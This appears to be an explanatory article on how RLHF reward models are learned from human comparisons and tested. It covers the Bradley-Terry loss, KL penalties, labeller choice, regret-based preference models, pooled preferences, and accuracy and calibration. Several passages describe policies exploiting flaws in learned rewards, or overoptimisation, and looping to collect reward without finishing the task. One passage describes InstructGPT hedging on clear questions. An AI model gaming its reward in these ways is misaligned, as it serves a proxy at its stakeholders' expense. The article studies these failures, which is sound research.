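# Testing whether reward models learned from human preferences give stakeholders what they want

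## What is being tested, and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People mark which of two behaviours they prefer, over many pairs. Researchers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives any behaviour a number. They then train the system, called the *policy*, to choose actions that earn high numbers. An action could be turning a steering wheel in a simulator or adding a word to an answer. Early work applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games, and it later became a common part of training language models.

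Developers can easily measure how well the reward model agrees with comparisons people have already made. They would rather know whether the trained policy does what its *stakeholders* want, meaning anyone whose wishes or interests the policy should serve, including people who never labelled anything. Good agreement is some evidence of that, but a policy trained on the reward model can still fail its stakeholders in many ways.

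### From comparisons to a reward model

For some tasks, people can easily recognise success but struggle to specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple reward based on the robot's sensors will often miss part of what people meant, and the robot will then optimise that reward without satisfying them. The paper's method instead learns a reward model from human comparisons, using three processes that run in parallel. The policy acts in its environment and learns from the current reward model. Software selects pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a contractor marks one as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far. Contractors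 needed three to five seconds for an average pair, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

With language models the stages mostly follow one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes three stages. First, labellers wrote examples of good answers, and researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Then labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs), and researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, researchers trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using only the reward model to score new answers that no labeller had compared.

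To get from choices to numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring behaviour A to behaviour B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When the two rewards are equal, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 98% when it is higher by 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

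For a language model, $r$ is the score of a whole answer to a prompt. In a control task, the reward comes at each step and is summed over the clip. For longer stretches, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a *trajectory* as a sequence of states and actions, and its *return* as the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted.

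Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used above, and training lowers the average over all pairs. A reward model that puts the preferred answer ahead by 1 incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair. One that scores the two answers equally incurs 0.69, and one that puts the wrong answer ahead by 1 incurs 1.31.

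The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 is uninformative on its own. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the two scores are far apart, but in practice they do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

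### Turning scores into behaviour

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, class the technique as a way of using more computation when answering. The technique is useful for experiments because any number of reward models can re-rank the same set of answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt once and ranked them with 113 reward models.

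*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. In each round, the policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models the usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Stiennon and colleagues gave one reward per finished summary, whereas a policy in a control task can collect reward at every step. Researchers may also gather labellers' comparisons of the new policy's behaviour midway through training and refit the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that this feedback kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In the InstructGPT project, by contrast, most comparisons came from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

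The *KL penalty* holds the policy near its starting point. During training the policy earns

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Malik and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their PPO runs. At that setting, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses about 0.12 of reward. A reward difference of 0.12 corresponds to a 53% preference, so even a faint preference pays for a tenfold rise in probability. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close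 to the kind that the reward model saw when researchers fitted it.

KL divergence also puts best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning on one scale. For best-of-n, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for a thousand. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) maximise the expected score while keeping the divergence below a budget $K$. In a simplified setting, where the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, they prove that no policy can gain more than $s\sqrt{2K}$ over its starting point. They also prove that, however large the budget, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A large budget is therefore of little use when the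 dataset is small, and may do harm.

It is less clear that the penalty protects quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of true human preference. At a given KL distance, adding the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably raise the gold score.

### Where stakeholders' wishes can get lost

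Five links separate what stakeholders want from the verdict on a trained policy:

stakeholders' interests → labellers' judgements → preference data → reward model → policy → judges' verdicts

Labellers' judgements may not reflect stakeholders' interests, because labellers usually judge on behalf of other people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers had not written the prompts and had to infer from the text alone what the writer wanted. There were about 40 labellers, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, while the stakeholders were far more numerous and do not agree among themselves. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases, so their preferences also influenced the labels. The paper also raises the case of a business customer who wants people to spend as long as possible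 on its platform, which those people may not want. Labellers and researchers can disagree too. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier summarisation project whose output the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

Turning judgements into data loses information. A labeller may find one answer more accurate and the other kinder, and lean slightly towards the first. An either-or label records only the choice, not the reasons or the strength of the preference. Labellers who compare clips of one or two seconds cannot see consequences that take longer to appear. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so researchers cannot use that data to tell a slip of attention from a real difference of opinion.

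In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists what a reward model combines into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. One number per answer cannot express a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A), which Lambert notes can arise from complex choices. Preference data is also limited, so two reward models may agree on every labelled pair and still rank a new behaviour in opposite ways.

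Researchers fit the reward model to predict people's choices, but then use it to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this discrepancy may lead to suboptimal policies. Lambert calls it objective mismatch, and describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". *Accuracy* here is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred behaviour higher. Malik and colleagues conclude from their own training runs that good RLHF requires good accuracy but is not guaranteed by it. One reason is that optimisation favours whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. Hard enough optimisation can raise the score while quality falls, which is called *overoptimisation*.

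**Policy to verdicts.** Judges see a sample of the policy's behaviour on selected prompts. The judges may come from the same pool as the labellers and share their blind spots. The standard can also change between training and judging. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Where the two standards conflict, a poor verdict may reflect the change of standard more than a failure of training.

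A fault introduced early in the process can persist into the final model. InstructGPT models sometimes hedged on questions that had a clear answer. When asked about firing a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, one replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. The labellers may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. The researchers did not test this, but if they are right, fitting the reward model more closely to the preference data would not have helped, because the fault was already in that data.

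### Aligned rewards and aligned policies

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward alignment* as the extent to which a reward function preserves a human stakeholder's preferences. The stakeholder ranks possible behaviours from better to worse, and the reward function ranks the same behaviours by their return. The more the two rankings agree, the better aligned the reward function is. The definition applies to both hand-written and learned reward functions.

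This is a property of the reward function, and a policy trained on that function may or may not share it. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the point with a driving task. A reward function gives a safe trip a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches one in six.

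Yet the function ranks the safe trip first, as people do. If training finds a policy that always drives safely, that policy will look perfectly aligned, and nobody will see the flaw in the reward. The flaw shows when the policy can't be perfectly safe, or part-way through training, when it has to choose between a risky drive and no drive. Muslimani and colleagues therefore think it too narrow to define alignment by the optimal policy alone, particularly where a system learns while in use and its behaviour during learning matters. Conversely, a reward function may rank everything correctly while the training algorithm fails to find good behaviour.

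Their measure assumes that the stakeholder's stated ranking reflects what the person really believes. They caution that the result may mislead if this assumption is wrong.

### Three claims that can fail separately

To say that RLHF gives stakeholders what they want is to make three claims at once:

1. A reward model that fits people's comparisons more closely yields a policy that people judge to be better.
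2. A learned reward yields a better policy than a hand-written one.
3. What judges approve is what stakeholders want.

To test the claim about fit, researchers would train the same starting policy against several reward models of differing accuracy, using the same algorithm and KL budget each time. People would then compare the resulting policies without knowing which was which. It would count against the claim if a policy's *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins, did not rise with the accuracy of its reward model. A win rate that rises at first and then levels off would limit the claim without refuting it. Best-of-n results alone are not enough to test the claim, because there the reward model only selects among answers from the unchanged policy.

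Comparing learned rewards with hand-written ones requires a measure that favours neither. In their benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues hid the task's own reward from the learner, trained on comparisons and then scored the policy by the hidden reward. This is a sound test of whether comparisons can recover a known goal, but because the hand-written reward defines success, it is a poor test of whether the learned reward is better. Stakeholders, or people who can speak for them, would have to judge both policies. The claim that learned rewards are better fails on any task where they prefer the policy trained on a competently written reward. A tie would also weaken the case for collecting comparisons where writing a reward by hand takes less work. Language tasks also have hand-written rewards, such as ROUGE, a formula that measures a summary's overlap with a reference text. Stiennon and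 colleagues report that people judged summaries optimised for the reward model to be better than those optimised for ROUGE.

Judges' approval diverges from stakeholders' interests when judges endorse behaviour that stakeholders turn out to reject or suffer from. Evidence of this has to come from outside the judging, whether from a fact-check of an answer that judges liked, the later regret of someone who acted on it, or the views of affected people who were never in the pool of judges. Neither adding more judges of the same kind nor testing the other two claims would reveal the problem. A reward model could fit the labellers' choices almost perfectly, and judges could prefer its policy to every hand-written alternative, while both labellers and judges mistake confident errors for good answers.

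## Collecting the comparisons: whom to ask and what their answers mean

### Stakeholders and the people who answer for them

A developer who wants a policy to serve its stakeholders first has to decide who they are. The stakeholders of a self-driving car include its passengers, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who may want it to drive differently. The developer decides whose wishes count by choosing whom to ask, perhaps without noticing, so collecting more preference data cannot settle that question. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the question open and rely on a "convenient-but-flawed assumption" that researchers can simply combine many people's preferences. They also warn that a reward function aligned only with a company's financial interests could harm users or exploit marginalised communities.

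Researchers often recruit labellers through crowdworking platforms. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran one experiment with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States, had an approval rating of at least 99% and had completed at least 100 earlier studies. They ran later experiments on Prolific, where they required fluent English and US residence. Knox and colleagues collected no demographic information about their labellers, so they cannot say which population those people represent. Such a pool may be good enough for studying how people judge a simple game, but it is a poor substitute for the people who will have to share a road with cars driven by the finished policy.

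Both teams used the same game. A delivery van moves one square at a time on a 10×10 grid. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. It loses one point for each move on ordinary road and two for each move on brick. Some squares hold a coin, which adds one point, or a roadblock, which subtracts one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded labellers who did badly on a comprehension test, or who ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. They could filter safely because they had written the game's rules and knew that hitting a sheep was the worst outcome. A developer who does not know the right answer cannot use such a filter to tell careless labellers from those with unusual preferences, and may remove both.

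### What labellers see and how they may answer

In the delivery game, labellers compared clips of three moves. The choice of clips matters because comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the reward model's zero point. In a task that ends when the policy reaches its goal, a wrong zero point can reverse the policy's behaviour. Suppose every step costs one point. Adding two points to each step turns the cost into a gain but doesn't change the difference between any two clips of equal length. The policy would then wander forever to collect more points instead of hurrying to the goal.

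Labellers can supply the missing information if some pairs contain clips of different lengths, for example one where the van arrives after two moves and one where it is still driving after three. Knox and colleagues collected an extra batch of comparisons for this purpose. Without that batch, the standard way of fitting a reward model produced policies that did worse than a van moving at random.

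Developers also have to choose how to word the question. In their first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which shows better behavior?", which they later replaced with the similar-sounding "Which path do you prefer?" They also cite studies in which people changed their answers once they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A labeller may therefore report either what she would like for herself or what she thinks a machine ought to learn, and the data will not show which.

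Finally, a labeller may find two clips equally good. In the delivery game she could answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a vote for each clip. On such a pair the loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both clips equally and 0.81 if it puts either one ahead by 1, so training on ties pulls the scores together. They dropped "can't tell" answers, which reveal more about the labeller than about the clips. In one experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, labellers gave that answer for between 3 and 27 of 500 pairs, depending on the group. If the interface forces a choice, indifferent labellers who pick at random only add noise, but a habit of picking the longer answer or the clip on the left would be recorded as a preference.

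### Summed rewards or good decisions

To learn a reward function from these answers, researchers need an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(A_t) - \sum_{t} r(B_t)\Big)$$

Here $r(A_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ of clip $A$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each clip's total reward as its score.

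Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy could collect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r(A_t) + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

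The bracket in the regret formula adds the reward earned during the clip to the most reward that could still be earned after it. A clip with only the best moves has a regret of zero, and every mistake raises the regret.

Suppose a van is five steps from its goal and loses one point per step, so its best possible return is −5. In one clip, the van takes two steps towards the goal. It loses two points and is now three steps away, so it can still finish with −5 and its regret is 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away from the goal. It also loses two points but is now seven steps away, so it can finish with −9 at best and its regret is 4. Because both clips have a partial return of −2, the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the clip in which the van moves towards the goal.

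The two models can also rank clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car that was about to crash steers clear with only a scrape. Partial return ranks the first clip higher, because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash has not happened yet, whereas regret ranks the second higher.

When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the average result of each action and ignore the actual result. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how researchers train them and word the question.

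The two models are equivalent if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the difference also largely disappears in most language model training, where labellers judge a single answer as one complete decision. The difference matters more for driving, robotics and long conversations, where a clip ends with something unfinished. Both models take the labeller's own reward as given, so neither accounts for labellers persuaded by a wrong answer.

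### Which model people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the two models against human judgments. They first taught labellers the rules of the delivery game, with points expressed as dollars, and let them drive the van. Each labeller then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After filtering, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They knew the reward function, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and check which better predicted answers that had not been used to fit the models.

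The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for a model that always predicts an even split. These losses mean the regret model typically gave a labeller's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Both models left a lot unexplained, though some of this was unavoidable because no model of this kind can achieve a loss below 0.69 on a pair marked "same".

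The researchers also grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is evidence that people consider more than the summed rewards, but weaker evidence that they follow the regret formula in particular.

The choice of model also affected the policies, mainly when data was scarce. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into training sets of different sizes, fitted a reward function to each and calculated the best policy for it. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With roughly 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often.

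Two features of the experiment worked against the researchers' own proposal. The researchers designed the game so that the best move was hard to spot, which makes regret harder for people to judge, and they collected the extra batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. But the human evidence comes from one map and a reward with six components, and the labellers had learned the rules and practised. Someone judging an unfamiliar robot may not know what a good decision looks like, which would make regret a less plausible description of her answers.

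Knox and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer answers based on regret. They prove that an unlimited supply of such answers would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, whereas answers based on partial return might not. In one of their examples, a policy chooses between a certain 0 and an even gamble that either wins 11 or loses 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the policy should take it. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the policy should refuse. A perfectly consistent labeller who compares outcomes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so her answers cannot show whether the policy should gamble. An inconsistent labeller's answers would be more informative, because she would make fewer mistakes when the outcomes were further apart. Standard reward learning depends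 on such inconsistency to measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most projects assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what these projects learn if people actually answer by regret. The result is the *optimal advantage function*:

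$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. An action's advantage is its $Q^*$ minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. A researcher who fits a sum of per-step scores to answers based on regret will therefore recover advantages rather than rewards.

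In the van example, every step has a true reward of −1, but the fitted function would give 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away from it. These values differ from the true rewards, but choosing the steps with the highest values still takes the van to the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that an exactly learned advantage function has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They offer this as an explanation of why the standard method works so well in practice even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly.

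Exact learning is unrealistic, however, and small errors can matter. If the best action in some state scores slightly above zero, the policy may find a loop with a positive total reward, and repeating it forever would yield more reward than finishing the task. Knox and colleagues found that the harm from such errors depends on the largest total reward around any loop. They recommend avoiding the problem by skipping reinforcement learning and taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

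The mistake also limits where a developer can reuse the learned function. If the destination moved to the other side of the map, a true reward for driving would still apply, but an advantage function would not, because how good a step east is depends on where the destination is.

The usual method for chat assistants treats each reply as if later turns in the conversation did not matter. That is hard to defend if the learned score is a reward, because a clarifying question has little immediate value and helps mainly in later turns. If labellers already take those turns into account, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct. Knox and colleagues favour this interpretation, which depends on labellers being able to judge where a conversation is heading.

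### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can respond to a poor match by changing the model or by changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach in the delivery game, with three interventions. In one, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret, which labellers were free to use or ignore. In another, the researchers taught labellers to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Some of them then judged a different game, set in space. The last intervention changed only the question. The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret.

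The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model's prediction, first for a control group and then for the intervention group.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return as target | Regret as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
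| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training labellers to follow regret did not carry over to the new game, and rewording the question had no significant effect on answers based on regret. Control groups already followed regret more closely than partial return, which left less room for improvement. The researchers also suspect fatigue, since labellers who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game. The groups were small, with nine or ten people each. The significance tests treat every answer as independent, although each person gave up to 50, so they overstate the evidence.

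In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, a question meant to make people judge expected outcomes significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new wording will have the effect they intend.

Answers that matched the intended preference model more closely did not always produce better policies. Labellers trained to use partial return gave answers that fit it far more often, yet the reward functions learned from those answers were worse than the control group's. The likely cause was a shortage of pairs in which one clip ended early, since adding 50 artificial pairs of that kind improved the results. In the space game, training labellers to use regret made no difference to how well their answers matched the regret model, but the resulting policies improved. The researchers judged these policy results by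 inspecting performance curves and did not test them for significance.

One objection is that teaching people to answer differently when their answers do not fit a method changes the evidence to suit the method. The training experiment is especially open to this criticism. Its final question for the partial-return group was "which path has the highest score so far?", which asks for a calculation instead of a preference. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), these labellers gave an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for labellers trained to use regret. Some of the partial-return group were evidently giving answers they did not believe in.

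Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's underlying reward alone and change only how she expresses it. This defence is reasonable when the learning algorithm can restore what the question leaves out. For instance, researchers may ask a labeller to ignore where the van is heading because the algorithm will later plan the whole route from the rewards she has revealed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether their interventions had merely taught people the rules of the game better. If they had, the answers should have fitted both models more closely, but they did not.

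In their experiments, though, the researchers had given everyone the reward function in advance. A developer who asks people about politeness or safe driving has no known reward function to check against, and cannot tell whether an intervention has clarified people's wishes or replaced them. Leaving the question vague doesn't solve this, because labellers still have to interpret it. A developer could at least ask labellers whether they agree with the rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, and treat low agreement as a warning.

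### When people want different things

The delivery experiments avoided disagreement about goals by teaching everyone the same reward. Real labellers bring their own. Suppose that 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, and that each person always chooses the kind she likes. Researchers pool the comparisons and fit a reward model, which puts short answers ahead by

$$r(\text{short}) - r(\text{long}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

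The model fits the data perfectly in the sense that it predicts a 60% preference for short answers, and 60% of the choices in the data favor short answers. No reward model could predict the choices better without information about who is asking, and collecting more data would not raise its accuracy above 60%.

A policy trained hard on this reward always gives short answers, so the same 40% of people never get the answers they prefer. A KL penalty of ordinary strength hardly helps. If the policy starts out giving short and long answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a short answer by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, and gives a long answer about three times in 10,000.

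With a much stronger penalty, at a $\beta$ of 1, the policy would give short answers 60% of the time and long ones 40% of the time. This matches the split in the population but serves people worse on average. A randomly chosen person would get the kind of answer she wants 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if every answer were short. Varying the answers at random spreads the failures across both groups without reducing them. To do better than 60%, the policy must adapt to what each person wants, using her answer to a question or information it already has.

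Either-or labels record which answer people prefer, but not how much they care. The majority might save a few seconds with a short answer while the minority cannot follow it at all, and the fitted reward would still be 0.41, because pooled comparisons count both groups' choices equally. This weakens the case for short answers as a fair majority decision, even though no other fixed style would please more people. The result also depends on recruitment. If only 45% of the next pool of labellers preferred short answers, the reward difference would change sign, and hard training would produce a policy that always wrote long ones.

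With three options, majority preferences can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. Suppose that, from best to worst, one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model assigns all three answers the same reward, as if everyone were indifferent between them, although nobody is.

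Pooled data also doesn't show why labellers disagree. If 60% of choices favour the short answer, people may have firm and opposite tastes, or each person may waver and choose the short answer 60% of the time. Always writing short answers is sensible if everyone wavers, but it is a bad policy for a divided population. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they record which labeller made each choice and ask the same people similar questions several times.

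### Testing reward models on personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture, each from a different user. Each question came with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it.

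The highest accuracy in any of the three areas was 75.9%, which Gemini-3-Flash achieved on lifestyle questions. It may have had an advantage because it had also written the answers. Most of the specialised reward models scored between 60% and 72%. In these tests, the reward models received the question and the answers but nothing about the user, so the results show how accurate general judgement is without personal information.

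The reward models became less accurate when they were given a user's past questions. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn this history into a list of likely wishes. Giving the reward models that list restored their accuracy and often improved it, so the history contained useful information that the reward models could not extract on their own.

The benchmark does not isolate personal taste as cleanly as Ma and colleagues claim. Human raters gave the preferred answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5, as intended. But they also rated the preferred answers 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by choosing the answer that is better in general. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the above-chance accuracy to an overlap between personal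 wishes and general quality. The raters checked answers against a list, and the users who had asked the questions did not take part. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it also cannot test whether a reward model learns someone's tastes over time.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts the quality of a policy's answers. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO training of a small language model, and had a model judge score the results against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Correlations were lower, at most 0.14, for an earlier personalised benchmark that drew on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare language models, and PRISM, a 2024 dataset of feedback from individual participants. With only six reward models, a rank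 correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Correlations this low from so few models cannot support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

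## Measuring agreement with held-out comparisons

Researchers usually fit the reward model to most of the comparisons they collect and keep the rest for testing. The standard test is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. A reward model that gets 720 out of 1,000 pairs right has an accuracy of 72%. Random scores would get about 50%.

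If a reward model agrees with the human preference on 72% of 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so two models that score 72% and 74% on different sets of that size may be equally good. Testing both on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Suppose a reward model gets 90% of easy pairs right and 60% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 75% if the test has equal numbers of each, but 66% if four pairs in five are hard. Accuracy also depends on how researchers split the data. When a labeller ranks nine answers to one prompt, the 36 resulting pairs all use the same nine answers, so a random split of the pairs would test the reward model on answers it was trained on. Holding back whole prompts avoids this. Holding back whole labellers is a harder test, because the reward model must predict the choices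 of people who, like most stakeholders, contributed nothing to its training.

### A ceiling set by the labellers

No reward model can reach 100% if the labels themselves are noisy. Suppose that two labellers who work independently choose the same answer on 73% of pairs. Suppose also that on every pair a labeller picks the more popular answer with the same probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, so

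$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

$$2p^2 - 2p + 0.27 = 0$$

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{0.46}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

A reward model can do no better than always giving the higher score to the answer most labellers prefer. Such a model will match a single labeller's choice on 84% of pairs, and better training cannot raise that figure.

Real pairs are not all equally hard, but the 84% survives as an upper limit. For a rate of agreement $A$ between two labellers, the highest possible accuracy is at most

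$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A - 1/2}{2}}$$

and it reaches this value only when every pair is equally contentious. At the other extreme, labellers might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the remaining 54%. Two labellers would still agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but the best possible accuracy would also be 73%, because nobody can predict an even split. Knowing only that labellers agree on 73% of pairs, a researcher can place the ceiling somewhere between 73% and 84%.

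The derivation assumes that labellers choose independently. If they discuss the pairs, they will agree more often and the calculated ceiling will be too high. It also assumes that the reward model has no information about who is choosing, since a model that knew each labeller's tastes could exceed the ceiling. The ceiling applies to single labels, but researchers can also use the majority choice of three labellers on each pair. If $p$ is 0.84 for every pair, the majority picks the more popular answer 93% of the time, and the ceiling rises to that figure.

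A reward model can therefore score well below 100% and still predict majority opinion fairly well. With $p$ at 0.84, a model that matches 75% of single labels must agree with the majority on about 87% of pairs. Researchers can make this correction only if several people have labelled the same pairs, which is not the case for most of the InstructGPT data. The correction also doesn't account for an error that most labellers share, because a reward model has to reproduce the error to reach the ceiling.

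### Calibration

Accuracy depends on which behaviour has the higher score, not on how much higher it is. But the difference in scores also predicts how often people will choose one behaviour over the other. A reward model is *calibrated* if these predictions match how often people actually do so. For example, among all the pairs where it predicts an 80% chance that people will choose a particular behaviour, they choose that behaviour 80% of the time.

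In the earlier example where 60% of people want short answers, a calibrated reward model scores short answers 0.41 higher. Another reward model might score them 4 higher, which implies that 98% of people want them. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the second greatly overstates how much people agree. Doubling every score also leaves accuracy unchanged, but it has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the KL penalty. It doesn't change which answer best-of-n sampling picks.

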